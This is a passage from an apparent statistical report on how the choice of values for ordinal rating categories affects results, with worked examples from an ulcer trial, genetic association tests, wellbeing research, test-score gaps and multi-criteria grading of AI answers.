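In the ulcer data, only the top two categories have to be merged. Of the 29 patients in them, 19 were on treatment B, a share of 0.655. The list of shares becomes 0.294, 0.444, 0.655, 0.655, and rescaling it so that the ends are 0 and 1 gives the scoring 0, 0.416, 1, 1. The mean is then 0.698 for B and 0.443 for A, and *t* is 2.508, the highest value that any admissible scoring gives.

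This scoring gives a difference in means of 0.255, slightly smaller than the largest difference, 0.281, which comes from splitting the scale at "at least two thirds healed". But its scores also vary less among patients, and *t* depends on both the difference and the variation.

### Finding the smallest *t*

When one group dominates, finding the smallest *t* doesn't require a regression. Every admissible scoring is a mixture of pass/fail scorings, one for each cut-off, with the gaps as the weights. In an equal mixture of two scorings, the difference in means is halfway between the two original differences. The standard deviation is at most halfway between the two original standard deviations, and usually less, because the highs and lows of the two scorings partly cancel. The ratio of the difference to the standard deviation therefore can't be lower than both original ratios. The same holds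 for any other proportions, so the smallest *t* must come from one of the pass/fail scorings, and a scale with *K* categories has only *K* − 1 of these to check.

| Cut-off | A | B | B minus A, in percentage points (95% interval) | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two thirds healed, or better | 63% | 84% | 22 (1 to 43) | 2.01 |
| At least two thirds healed | 31% | 59% | 28 (5 to 52) | 2.32 |
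| Healed | 19% | 34% | 16 (−6 to 37) | 1.42 |

The scoring that counts only complete healing gives the smallest *t*, 1.42. The argument fails if neither group dominates, because a negative difference becomes more negative when it is divided by a smaller standard deviation. The analyst then finds the smallest and largest *t* by running isotonic regression twice, with the two groups swapped in the second run.

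For the ulcer trial, *t* runs from 1.42 to 2.508, so the critical value of 2.00 lies inside the range. Equal spacing gives 2.36, so an analyst who used only that scoring would have reported a significant result. Whether the difference is significant depends mostly on the value given to "at least two thirds healed". If that value is 0.43 or more, the difference is significant whatever the value of the category below, and if it is 0.37 or less, the difference is never significant. Doctors can therefore rely on the result if they count a nearly healed ulcer as almost as good as a healed one, but not if they care mainly about complete healing.

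### When all scorings agree, and when they don't

The result is clearer in the juvenile court records, where the difference between boys and girls is significant under every scoring, with the absolute value of *t* between 4.22 and 5.85. The pooling algorithm merges no categories here, because the boys' share of the cases already rises with each more severe outcome.

An antismoking advertisement gave the opposite result. In a survey, 97 smokers and 281 non-smokers rated it on five categories from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like". Neither group dominates, and *t* runs from −0.81 to 1.05, so no scoring makes the difference significant. The groups may still differ, because a sample can fail to reveal a real difference, and Kimeldorf and colleagues go too far in saying that the result shows no difference between them.

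If neither group dominates, significance under every scoring is impossible, because some intermediate scoring must make the two means equal.

When the range of *t* includes the critical value, Kimeldorf and colleagues advise the analyst to report the smallest and largest *t* with the scorings that produce them, and then to ask whether those scorings make sense for the subject. The analyst must justify the chosen scoring on scientific grounds. They explicitly warn against using the extreme scorings to make a result significant or insignificant at will. They report that when they applied the method to published data, the range fell entirely on one side of the critical value more often than they had expected, though they give no count.

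The critical value is an approximation for ordinal data. Both extremes could slightly exceed it even though an exact test, based on reshuffling the patients between groups, falls just short of significance for some scoring.

*Optimized Scorings For Ordinal Data For The General Linear Model* (Gautam, Kimeldorf and Sampson, 1996) extends the basic idea from two groups to general linear models, which include regression and comparisons of several groups.

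### Categories with only a partial order

Sometimes the categories have no complete order, for example when an analyst can't decide whether a missing point is better than a contradicted one. Sampson and Singh (2002), in *Min and max scorings for two sample partially ordered categorical data*, adapted the method to such cases. A scoring is admissible if it respects every comparison the analyst is willing to make. If the analyst hasn't ordered two categories, either can have the higher value.

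Their main example is a trial in which 200 patients received a treatment and 200 received a control. They altered the figures from a confidential study. The physician and the patient each rated the change on a four-category scale, which gives 16 possible combinations. One combination is at least as good as another if neither rating is lower. If one rating is higher and the other is lower, the two combinations have no set order.

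With more than one rating, cut-offs are replaced by what Sampson and Singh call upper sets. An upper set is a collection of rating combinations that contains every combination at least as good as one of its members. One group dominates another if its share in every upper set is at least as large. A 4-by-4 table has 70 upper sets, counting the empty set and the whole table. Adding a third rating with four categories raises the number to 232,848, so the amount of calculation grows quickly.

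The treatment group dominated, yet *t* ranged from 0.585 to 9.474. The lowest value came from a scoring that gives 0 to patients whom both the physician and the patient put in the worst category, and 1 to everyone else. Only 7 patients in the control group and 5 in the treatment group were in that worst combination, so this scoring gives all but 12 patients the same value. Sampson and Singh judged it far less meaningful clinically than the scoring behind the highest value, which roughly gives the full score if either person chose the top category and otherwise follows the physician's rating. Although the range straddles the threshold for significance, few doctors would hesitate over this case.

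A weaker order excludes fewer scorings and so widens the range of results. Sampson and Singh compared the jobs of fathers and sons in Britain and Denmark. Their order ranked sons only against sons whose fathers had the same status, and did not rank moves up against moves down. Across the scorings this order allowed, *t* ranged from −15.18 to 17.80, so the results barely indicate which country had more mobility. With no order at all, the largest squared correlation, multiplied by the sample size, is the standard chi-squared statistic for unordered categories.

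### Looking for the strongest result

Geneticists face a three-category problem in which the middle value has a biological meaning. To test whether a gene variant is more common among people with a disease, researchers score the genotypes with zero, one and two copies of the variant as 0, *x* and 1, then apply the Cochran-Armitage trend test. If the variant is recessive, one copy has no effect and the best *x* is 0. If it is dominant, one copy has the full effect and the best *x* is 1. If each copy adds the same amount, the best *x* is 1/2. For complex diseases, researchers usually don't know which applies.

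Choosing the wrong value of *x* can make a test much less likely to detect a real effect. *Order-restricted Scores Test for the Evaluation of Population-based Case-control Studies* (Hothorn and Hothorn, 2009) reports simulations with 200 patients and 200 healthy controls. The test with *x* = 1 detected a dominant variant 91% of the time, while the test with *x* = 0 detected it only 23% of the time.

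A researcher can run the test with all three values and keep the largest result, but this maximum needs its own critical value, because the largest of three results exceeds the usual one by chance more often than a single result does. Zheng, Freidlin and Gastwirth (2006), in *Comparison of robust tests for genetic association using case-control studies*, warn that running two tests and then choosing the significant one raises the rate of false positives. The correct critical value comes from the maximum's null distribution, which describes how large the maximum tends to be when the variant has no connection with the disease. Freidlin and colleagues proposed such a test, called MAX, in 2002 and approximated its null distribution by simulation. Hothorn and Hothorn later showed how to calculate it directly. In their simulations, MAX detected the variant 84% to 86% of the time, however it was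 inherited. The best test for each case detected it 88% to 91% of the time, so protecting against a wrong guess about inheritance lowered the detection rate by only a few percentage points. Jiang, Guo and Wang (2023), in *Screening properties of trend tests in genetic association studies*, still list MAX among the most widely used methods in the field.

Hothorn and Hothorn illustrate the correction with a small study of melanoma.

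| Copies of the variant | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 8 | 47 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |

The standardised test result is 2.19 for *x* = 0, 1.70 for *x* = 1/2 and 0.69 for *x* = 1. Taken alone, the first has a one-sided *p*-value of 0.014, meaning that a result at least this high would occur 1.4% of the time if the variant had no effect. Correcting for the choice of the largest of three results raises the *p*-value to 0.030. The simplest correction, multiplying the uncorrected *p*-value by three, would give 0.043, which is too severe because the three tests use the same people and their results tend to rise and fall together. Searching 101 values of *x* instead of three raises the corrected *p*-value only to 0.0315, because neighbouring values give almost the same test.

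The correction matters most when a researcher chooses the scoring after seeing the data. A researcher who chose *x* = 1/2 beforehand would have a significant result, with a *p*-value of 0.044. If the researcher instead picked it from the three scorings afterwards, the corrected *p*-value would be 0.087.

The middle value that produces a significant maximum also isn't necessarily the right one. Hothorn and Hothorn conclude that the melanoma variant looks recessive but that they can't rule out an additive effect. In their simulations, the scoring with the smallest *p*-value matched the true type of inheritance in about 70% of samples for dominant and recessive variants, and in 53% for additive ones.

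Chen and Wang (2014), in *The Assignment of Scores Procedure for Ordinal Categorical Data*, tried several scorings without correcting for the search. They reanalysed data on 32,574 births to see whether malformations were linked to the mother's drinking, recorded in five categories from none to six or more drinks a day. The *p*-value was 0.55 with scores based on ranks, 0.18 with equally spaced scores, 0.01 with the midpoint of each category in drinks, and 0.002 with scores from a skewed curve, the lognormal. The last value is one-sided while the others are two-sided, and its two-sided equivalent would be 0.005. Chen and Wang took this smallest *p*-value as a sign that the lognormal scores fit the data well, but a small *p*-value is not evidence for a scoring. The skewed scores may be reasonable, since the categories widen towards the top, but the case for them has to come from the effects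 of alcohol or from the number of drinks.

The method of Kimeldorf and colleagues gives the full range of the standardised result for these births, which is 0.18 to 3.46. The upper end depends heavily on a single malformation among the babies of the 38 heaviest drinkers.

### Combining sampling error with unset values

Someone who reports on every scoring could be claiming either that B is better than A whatever values the categories take, or that A and B differ under at least one scoring. The two claims need opposite treatment.

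The claim that B is better under every scoring requires a positive difference at every cut-off in the population, so the test at each cut-off has to pass. No correction for multiple testing is needed. If the claim is false, at least one cut-off has no real difference in B's favour, and a test at the 5% level will pass there at most 5% of the time. All the tests can pass only if that one does, so the chance of wrongly accepting the claim is also at most 5%. In the ulcer trial, B is ahead at every cut-off in the sample, so the data don't suggest that A is better under any scoring. But the test fails at "healed", so they don't establish that B is better under every scoring.

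This rule reduces power. If three independent tests each had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, all three would detect it about half the time. Tests on the same patients are correlated, so the loss is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of cut-offs.

For the second claim, the analyst may use the largest *t* but must compare it with the null distribution of the largest *t*. Kimeldorf and colleagues note that when the groups don't differ, the smallest *t* tends to be lower than the *t* for any fixed scoring and the largest tends to be higher, so the ordinary critical value is too strict for the smallest and too lenient for the largest. Their *t* of 2.508 for the ulcer trial would have an ordinary two-sided *p*-value of about 0.015, which is too small if the analyst found the scoring by searching for a large *t*.

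An analyst can combine the two kinds of uncertainty in a form that is easier to read by calculating a 95% confidence interval for the difference at each cut-off, then taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. For the ulcer trial this gives −6 to 52 points, or −0.06 to 0.52 on the scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary 95% interval for any admissible scoring lies inside these limits, because the standard error of a weighted average is never larger than the same weighted average of the standard errors. A reader who fixed a scoring before seeing the data can therefore rely on these limits, but a guarantee for all scorings at once requires somewhat wider intervals at each cut-off.

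### Ways to present the result

Reporting the range of results across scorings works for a scale of any length and requires no opinion about the middle values. But the ends of the range may come from scorings that nobody would defend, as in the trial with two raters, and readers can't tell this from the range alone. Printing the scoring next to each end lets them judge whether it is defensible.

For a three-category scale, a curve can show the result at every middle value. Hothorn and Hothorn report the numbers for such a curve from the melanoma study. The corrected *p*-value is 0.032 when the middle value *x* is 0, crosses 0.05 just below *x* = 0.32, and rises to 0.39 at *x* = 1. Two middle values require a map instead of a curve, and three or more have too many dimensions to plot on a page.

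The break-even value is the one point on the curve where the conclusion changes. For systems A and B it is 1/3. This is the shortest format and often the most useful, because readers only have to decide whether a partly done task is worth more or less than that value. But it doesn't show how far apart the systems are on either side. It also varies from sample to sample, and can vary a great deal when the two systems have similar numbers of partly done tasks, because the formula divides by the difference between those numbers.

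For longer scales, a table of cut-off shares is often better than any of these. Readers can use it to calculate the difference in means for their own values. If the table also gives the number of ratings in each category, they can repeat the test.

The remaining format is to report the share of admissible scorings that support each conclusion. Kimeldorf and colleagues suggest this when some scorings give a significant result and others don't, comparing the volumes of the two sets. For the ulcer trial, about 85% of the scorings give a significant difference if all are weighted equally.

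Decision analysts developed a similar idea for choices between options that several criteria describe. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, introduced stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which doesn't ask decision makers how much each criterion matters. It works out which valuations would make each option the best one, and gives each option an index of how acceptable it is. A later version, *SMAA-2*, counts every rank and not only first place. Applied to the middle value of the three example systems, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, it would give these shares:

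| System | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

*Ordinal criteria in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (2003) extends the approach to criteria that only rank the options, by simulating numbers that agree with the ranking. In *Locating a waste treatment facility by using stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, Lahdelma, Salminen and Hokkanen used it to help choose a site near Lappeenranta, Finland, with only ordinal measurements and no information about anyone's preferences. The method can also include measurement error by representing uncertain measurements as probability distributions in the simulation.

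A share of scorings has no meaning until someone chooses a probability distribution over them, and the order of the categories doesn't supply one. Even if an analyst treats all values as equally likely, the result depends on which quantity is treated this way. Suppose two analysts have the same information and agree that a partly done task is worth between a tenth of a done task and a whole one. The first treats every middle value from 0.1 to 1 as equally likely and finds that B beats A with a probability of 74%. The second considers how many partly done tasks equal one done task and treats every number from 1 to 10 as equally likely. B then wins only if the number is below 3, which has a probability of 22%.

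On longer scales a uniform distribution also favours equal spacing, because the average of all increasing scorings, each counted equally, is the equally spaced one. With four categories, the two middle values average 1/3 and 2/3. If the analyst of the ulcer trial instead draws the value of "at least two thirds healed" evenly between 0 and 1, and then the value of the category below it evenly between 0 and that number, the share of significant scorings drops from 85% to about 62%.

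Under the uniform distribution, scorings cluster more closely around equal spacing as categories are added. The middle value of a three-category scale has a standard deviation of 0.29 around 0.5, compared with 0.15 for the central value of a scale from 0 to 10. Scorings close to pass/fail counting have almost no probability on the longer scale, so a result that holds for 95% of scorings may still fail for someone who counts only ratings of 8 or more. An analyst who reports the share of scorings for which a result holds should also name the distribution used and give the range of the result across scorings.

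## How far must the values move to overturn a result, and how often does that happen?

The range across scorings treats every admissible scoring equally. On a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, one such scoring treats everyone from 0 to 3 as equally miserable and everyone from 4 to 10 as equally content. Few people would accept that description of satisfaction, but a single scoring like this can stop an analyst from concluding that one group is more satisfied than another. Kaiser and Lepinteur doubt that such scorings deserve the same weight as mild departures from equal spacing. An analyst who agrees can exclude some scorings in advance, or measure how far the values must move before the result changes.

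### Limits on the gaps

Suppose graders rate 100 answers from each of two systems, E and F, on five categories.

| Cut-off | E | F | E minus F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 2 or higher | 0.92 | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| Category 3 or higher | 0.68 | 0.60 | +0.08 |
| Category 4 or higher | 0.42 | 0.40 | +0.02 |
| Category 5 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |

Equal spacing puts E ahead by 0.04, the average of the four differences. But F has more top ratings, so neither system dominates.

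An analyst could require symmetric scoring, in which each gap in the lower half of the scale equals its counterpart in the upper half. With five categories, this fixes the middle category at 0.5 and leaves one number to choose. The top and bottom cut-offs then have equal gaps, as do the two inner ones, so the analyst can add the differences within each pair. If neither total is negative, E cannot fall behind under any symmetric scoring. Here the totals are 0.06 and 0.10, so E leads under all of them.

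Assuming symmetric values makes sense for a scale whose labels mirror each other around a neutral point, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Raters could test the assumption by placing the labels on a line. There is little reason to assume symmetry for a rubric that runs from failed to done, where it would force the middle value to be 0.5.

A more flexible limit is that no gap may be more than *r* times as large as another. Let *P* be the sum of the cut-off differences in the leader's favour, and *N* the total size of the differences against it. The scoring least favourable to the leader makes the gaps as large as the limit allows where the leader trails, and as small as it allows elsewhere, so the leader stays ahead under every permitted scoring if *P* is greater than *rN*. For E and F, *P*/*N* is 0.22/0.06, or about 3.7, so F can overtake E only if some gap is more than about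 3.7 times another. For systems A and B from the earlier example, the ratio is 2, so B stays ahead as long as the step from partly done to done is worth less than twice the step from failed to partly done.

To justify a value of *r*, an analyst could ask the people who use the work how many partly done tasks they would accept in place of one done task. Records of how long partly done tasks take to finish would also help if the main benefit of the work is saving time.

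Sometimes the analyst knows only whether the gaps between the values of neighbouring categories shrink or grow towards the top of the scale. Gaps that never grow represent diminishing returns, as when the first few repairs to a program remove most of its faults. Gaps that never shrink suit ratings of progress on a bridge, which is useful only near completion, or a severity scale on which each category covers ten times as many victims as the one below.

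Any scoring whose gaps never grow is a weighted average of scorings that each space the categories equally up to some point and give every category above that point the value 1. The leader therefore can't fall behind if the running total of the cut-off differences, starting from the lowest cut-off, never becomes negative. This condition, called second-order stochastic dominance, is weaker than ordinary dominance because a lead at low cut-offs can make up for a deficit at higher ones. E meets it, with running totals of 0.12, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.16.

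For gaps that never shrink, the analyst starts the running total from the top. It begins at −0.06, so F can overtake. Each limit leaves a different range for E's lead:

| Permitted scorings | E minus F |
|---|---|
| All admissible scorings | −0.06 to 0.12 |
| Symmetric | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| No gap more than twice another | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Gaps never grow towards the top | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Gaps never shrink towards the top | −0.06 to 0.04 |

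Analysts should declare their limits before they see the ratings. In the comparison of A and B, a limit of *r* = 1.9 makes B the clear winner, while a limit of 2.1 leaves the comparison open. An analyst who knows that the result changes at *r* = 2 could defend either limit, and readers could not tell whether the analyst chose it before or after seeing the result. An analyst who has seen the data can still report the value at which the result changes and let readers apply their own limit.

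### The non-linearity cost

Kaiser and Lepinteur assign each scoring a cost that measures how far it departs from equal spacing. They set five conditions for this cost. It should run from 0 for equal spacing to 1 for a scoring that puts the whole distance between the lowest and highest categories into a single gap. It should rise whenever the gaps become more unequal, and it should not depend on where in the scale a large gap falls. Small changes in the gaps should change the cost only slightly. Finally, how far one gap departs from equal spacing should not affect how much another gap's departure counts toward the cost.

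Several formulas meet these conditions. The one they mainly use is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value:

cost = SD(gaps) / (√(*K* − 2) / (*K* − 1))

With three categories, the gaps are *m* and 1 − *m*. Their standard deviation is |*m* − 1/2|, which can be at most 1/2, so the cost is |2*m* − 1|. The cost is 1/3 at the break-even value for A and B (*m* = 1/3) and 2/3 at the break-even value for A and C (*m* = 1/6).

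For scorings from the start of the report, the departure from equal spacing is 0.17 for the referee codes that skip zero, 0.25 for the relevance codes 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and 0.53 for the codes 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41. It is always 1 for pass/fail counting. A departure of 0.1 is as large as that of a mixture of 90% equal spacing and 10% pass/fail counting.

The cost ignores which part of the scale is stretched because Kaiser and Lepinteur had no evidence about where people stretch it. With such evidence, it would be wrong to treat all parts of the scale alike. For something like the bridge, a scoring with a large final gap is more plausible than equal spacing, yet it has a high cost.

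### Finding the cheapest reversal

To test a result, the analyst looks for the smallest change in the category values that overturns it. A difference in means or a regression coefficient is overturned when its sign changes. The search is fast because the analyst calculates the cut-off differences, or runs the yes/no regressions, only once.

There is also a closed formula. Write *M* for the average of the cut-off differences, which is the difference in means under equal spacing with the ends at 0 and 1, and *V* for their variance across the *K* − 1 cut-offs. The cheapest reversal costs:

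|*M*| / √((*K* − 2)*V*)

For a regression, the yes/no coefficients replace the cut-off differences, and *M* is the ordinary coefficient divided by the distance between the highest and lowest codes. Reversing a large lead requires a large change in the category values, but a smaller change is enough if the lead varies a lot between cut-offs, because the analyst can move weight to the cut-offs where the lead is smallest or negative.

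For E and F, *M* is 0.04 and *V* is 0.0046, so the cost is 0.04/√(3 × 0.0046), or 0.34. The scoring that achieves this changes each gap in proportion to how far its cut-off difference lies from the average:

gap at cut-off *k* = 1/(*K* − 1) − *M*(*D*<sub>*k*</sub> − *M*) / ((*K* − 1)*V*)

The two means are equal when the four gaps are 0.08, 0.16, 0.29 and 0.47. Any further move in the same direction puts F ahead. A different scoring keeps the ratio between gaps as small as possible. Its top gap is 3.7 times each of the others, and its overall departure from equal spacing is 0.40, so an analyst has to choose which kind of departure to limit.

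The formula holds only if a reversal is possible, which rules out cases of dominance, and none of the gaps it produces is negative. For the juvenile court records, where the boys dominate, it gives an impossible cost of 3.2. If a gap is negative, the formula understates the cost, and the analyst has to set some gaps to zero, solve for the others and keep the valid solution with the lowest cost. Kaiser and Lepinteur provide an algorithm and software for this.

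The same approach finds the smallest change in scoring that gives a chosen ratio between two coefficients. Reversals of statistical significance are harder to find because the standard error also changes with the scoring. Kaiser and Lepinteur search for them numerically. They can't prove that the search finds the smallest change, but it usually reached the same answer from different starting points.

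### How people space a scale from 0 to 10

To interpret a cost of 0.34, we need to know how unevenly people use a scale. In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur studied this in 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain, recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Respondents first rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each category and moved the sliders to show how far apart the categories had seemed when they answered. The end sliders were fixed, and the others started in random positions to avoid suggesting a particular spacing.

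The researchers first tested each respondent's comprehension by asking them to reproduce a given uneven spacing, and they required at least 60 seconds on the task itself. If a respondent's spacing was nearly even, they asked whether the respondent had meant it to be equal, and if so counted its departure from equal spacing as zero. They also estimated each respondent's tendency to leave the sliders near their random starting points, and adjusted for it.

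Among the 883 people who passed both an attention check and the comprehension test, the mean cost was 0.174, with a 95% interval from 0.161 to 0.187. For all 1,127 people, without corrections, the mean was 0.184, and other combinations of checks and corrections give between 0.149 and 0.198. Setting the sliders at random would give a mean cost of about 0.3. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat 0.15 to 0.20 as the plausible range.

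About 36% of respondents said they had wanted equal spacing, roughly another third had a cost below 0.2, and very few had a cost above 0.5. Better-educated and white respondents used the scale slightly more evenly. Age, income and the other characteristics in the survey predicted almost nothing about how evenly people used it.

The average of people's costs can't be lower than the cost of their average scoring, and may be much higher. If one person stretches the bottom of the scale and another stretches the top, both have a positive cost, although their average scoring may be equally spaced. A regression applies one scoring to everybody, so the average cost of 0.174 probably overstates the departure from equal spacing that matters there, as long as the differences between people's scorings are unrelated to the groups being compared. Careless slider movements also raise the figure, because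 the cost can't be negative.

Three other methods produced similar figures. In the first, researchers told a random half of a sample to treat the scale as evenly spaced, then compared the two halves' answers and inferred how the other half had used it. In the second, 508 people in a survey by Correa Mackliff stated the size of each gap directly. In the third, people rated their height and weight from 0 to 10 and then gave the real measurements, which shows how many centimetres or kilograms each step covers.

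| Method | Cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use even steps | 0.119 | 0.084 to 0.153 |
| Stated gaps | 0.124 | 0.116 to 0.132 |
| Height, 2024 survey | 0.137 | 0.101 to 0.179 |
| Height, 2026 survey | 0.140 | 0.103 to 0.188 |
| Weight, 2024 survey | 0.171 | 0.115 to 0.233 |
| Weight, 2026 survey | 0.235 | 0.180 to 0.294 |

The methods rest on different assumptions, so their rough agreement is good evidence that people use this scale with moderately uneven steps. But the height and weight figures apply to satisfaction only if people use scales in much the same way whatever they are rating.

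Using the range of 0.15 to 0.20 for other rubrics is much riskier. People are more likely to think of even steps when the categories are numbers from 0 to 10 than when they are labels such as "failed", "partly done" and "done". How uneven the gaps can be at a given cost also depends on the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a cost of 0.20 allows one gap to be 3.5 times as large as each of the others. With three categories, it allows a ratio of only 1.5, which keeps the middle value between 0.4 and 0.6.

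Under that limit, the reversal between A and B would be implausible, because it requires an unevenness of 0.33. But the slider experiment measures how people understood a question about themselves, not what partial work is worth to a user. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that they studied only one type of wellbeing scale and could not determine the shape of the unevenness. For another rubric, it would be better to repeat the experiment with the people who use its results.

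### How often published wellbeing results reverse

Kaiser and Lepinteur then applied the method to published research on wellbeing. They searched the 30 top-ranked economics journals for papers from January 2010 to May 2025 and found 97 that explained individuals' life satisfaction, happiness or a similar rating. They reproduced 73 of these, and the other 24 had no usable replication files or relied on protected data. The resulting database, WellBase, contains 1,610 regressions and 28,522 coefficients.

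About 60% of the coefficients change sign under at least one increasing scoring, and about 25% do so within the plausible range of costs. Two other cost formulas, each with its own plausible range from the slider data, give shares of 28% and 30%, so the choice of formula matters little.

The 25% is a share of coefficients, not of published conclusions. About 81% of the coefficients are for control variables, such as age or religion, and do not appear in the papers. The typical coefficient in the database has a *t* of about 1.6, too low for significance, so sampling error alone often leaves its sign in doubt. Small coefficients like these are also the easiest to reverse.

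Kaiser and Lepinteur describe reversals at a plausible cost as "virtually non-existent" among estimates that are significant at the 5% level and that papers discuss in their text. Their list of main findings is a little less reassuring. It covers the 27 papers that are mostly about wellbeing and contains 87 significant findings, not counting a group of state-by-state effects. For 29 of these, some scoring reverses the result, and for 9 the cost is below 0.20. They write that 95% of such reversals need more than 0.20, but only 20 of the 29 in the list do. One of the nine is the finding that people are still less satisfied five to six years after losing a spouse, which reverses at a cost of 0.08. Their lower satisfaction in the first year holds under every scoring.

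Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, had already found that reversals were impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables in German data. The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent because Kaiser worked on both.

### Significance and relative size

Significance is more fragile than sign for results close to the threshold:

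| Original result | Change | Plausible cost | Any increasing scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant at 5% | Loses significance | 15% | 24% |
| Not significant at 5% | Becomes significant | 30% | 60% |

Among the estimates that the papers discuss in their text, about 85% of those with a *p*-value between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance through a plausible change in the category values. About 95% of those with a *p*-value below 0.001 stay below 0.05 however the categories are scored.

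Ratios of coefficients vary much more than signs. Nine of the studies estimate the effects of both unemployment and household income. Economists divide one by the other to work out how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. Averaged over the studies, the effect of unemployment is 2 to 5 times that of a one-unit rise in log income under plausible scorings, and 1 to 10 times across all scorings.

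In 1.2 million answers to a Gallup survey in the United States, unemployment lowers people's rating of their lives and income raises it under every increasing scoring, but the amount of money needed to offset unemployment depends on the scoring. For someone on the median income of $54,000, equal spacing implies that it would take about $226,000 a year. Scorings with a cost of up to 0.20 give anything from $186,000 to $312,000. The sample is so large that sampling error is a minor concern, and a larger sample would not narrow this range.

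### Which results are fragile

A coefficient's *t*-statistic under equal spacing is the best predictor of whether its sign can reverse. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of *t* goes with a 27-percentage-point drop in the chance that some scoring reverses the sign. Adding *t* to the other predictors raises the share of variation explained from 16% to 41%. The closed formula suggests that this is because *t* is high when the coefficient is large relative to its noise, and the values must move further from equal spacing to reverse a large coefficient.

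Coefficients from natural experiments, randomised trials and policy reforms were 9 percentage points less likely to be reversible than coefficients on people's own characteristics with the same *t*. Larger samples had fewer reversals, but only because they raise *t*. Kaiser and Lepinteur conclude that robustness is partly within researchers' control, but comparing existing papers can't establish this, because the topics studied with natural experiments may have effects that are more even across the scale.

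To see whether wellbeing is a special case, they also reproduced 16 papers from the five leading economics journals that used rating scales for other topics, with 23,104 coefficients. The share of coefficients that some increasing scoring can reverse was 58% for trust, 56% for attitudes to risk, 44% for political preferences and 47% for the remaining topics, compared with 41% for wellbeing papers in the same journals. They did not measure how people space the scales for trust or risk, so there is no plausible range for those scales comparable to the one for life satisfaction.

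### Whether a test-score gap grows

School test scores, like survey ratings, are ordinal. In the United States, black children on average score lower than white children in reading, and earlier studies found that the gap widens sharply in the first years of school, which suggests that schools are part of the cause. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, asked whether this widening depends on how the tests are scored.

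They used two American surveys, the CNLSY and the ECLS-K, which tested the same kinds of skill from kindergarten to third grade. They measured the gap in each grade as the difference between the two groups' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade. Then, among the scorings that keep the scores in the same order, they looked for those that make the gap grow least and most.

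| Survey and scoring | Kindergarten | Third grade | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNLSY, published scores | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| CNLSY, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| CNLSY, most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ECLS-K, published scores | 0.40 | about 0.75 | about 0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The gap has the same direction in every row, but its growth can disappear or nearly double. Growth depends on the scoring because it compares gaps in different parts of the scale. In the ECLS-K, about 95% of children started kindergarten with a score below the lowest third-grade score, so a scoring that puts the low scores closer together shrinks the kindergarten gap and barely changes the third-grade gap.

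Bond and Lang thought these ranges were too wide to be useful and found the extreme scorings hard to believe. The extreme scorings in the CNLSY were step functions, with scores nearly constant over long stretches and separated by large jumps. For the ECLS-K, they allowed only smooth curves, but the range was still wide. They then used outside evidence, choosing the smooth scoring under which an early test best predicts a later one.

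In the CNLSY, the scoring that best linked a vocabulary test at age three to the kindergarten reading test turned the growth of 0.36 into a slight fall of 0.05. The evidence for that scoring is thin, because it raised the correlation between the two tests only from 0.32 to 0.35, and about 18% of third-graders scored above the range covered by the kindergarten data. In the ECLS-K, the best-predicting scoring raised the correlation between the first and last tests from 0.54 to 0.62, and the gap still clearly widened by third grade. In the published version, Bond and Lang (2013) conclude that plausible scorings reverse the growth in the CNLSY and greatly reduce it in the ECLS-K during the early school years.

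In a follow-up, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2013) scaled test scores by the years of schooling that children with those scores could expect to complete. They found no racial component in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school, and socioeconomic differences explained most or all of the gap itself. They attribute the widening in earlier studies mainly to measurement error in the early grades. Because their scale is in years of schooling, the distances between scores no longer depend on how the test's designers numbered them. But someone who thinks that finishing high school matters more than a further year at university could still space the scores differently.

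## What happens when several ratings are combined into one verdict?

People who grade AI systems often use several scales at once. For example, they may rate two answers for correctness, clarity and safety, and then have to say which is better overall. To combine the ratings, they need a weight for each criterion and values for the middle categories of every scale, and an ordinal rubric provides neither.

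Weights can be missing even when there are no middle categories. Suppose a rubric has only two yes-or-no questions, whether an answer is correct and whether it is under 100 words. One answer is correct but too long, and another is short but wrong. Most readers would prefer the correct one, but they are relying on their own view of what matters, because the rubric doesn't rank the questions.

### The additive model

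The most common way to combine criteria is to give every category on every criterion a value and add up the values that an answer earns:

total = *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *u*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the value of the category that the answer received on criterion *i*. The lowest category of each criterion has the value 0, and the values of the highest categories add up to 1, so scores range from 0 for the worst possible answer to 1 for the best.

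The weight of a criterion is the value of its highest category. Dividing all of a criterion's values by its weight gives an ordinary scoring from 0 to 1, so the same total can be written as a weighted average:

total = *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*v*<sub>*n*</sub>

A weight measures how much a move from the lowest to the highest category on one criterion is worth, compared with the same move on the others. It therefore depends on where the scale begins and ends. If the lowest category for tone changes from "abusive" to "slightly cold", the move to the top is worth less, and the weight for tone should fall. Asking people how important tone is without showing them the categories won't produce the right weight.

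An analyst who combines *n* criteria with *K* categories each has to choose *n*(*K* − 2) middle values and *n* − 1 weights. For four criteria with five categories each, that is 15 numbers, compared with three for a single five-category scale.

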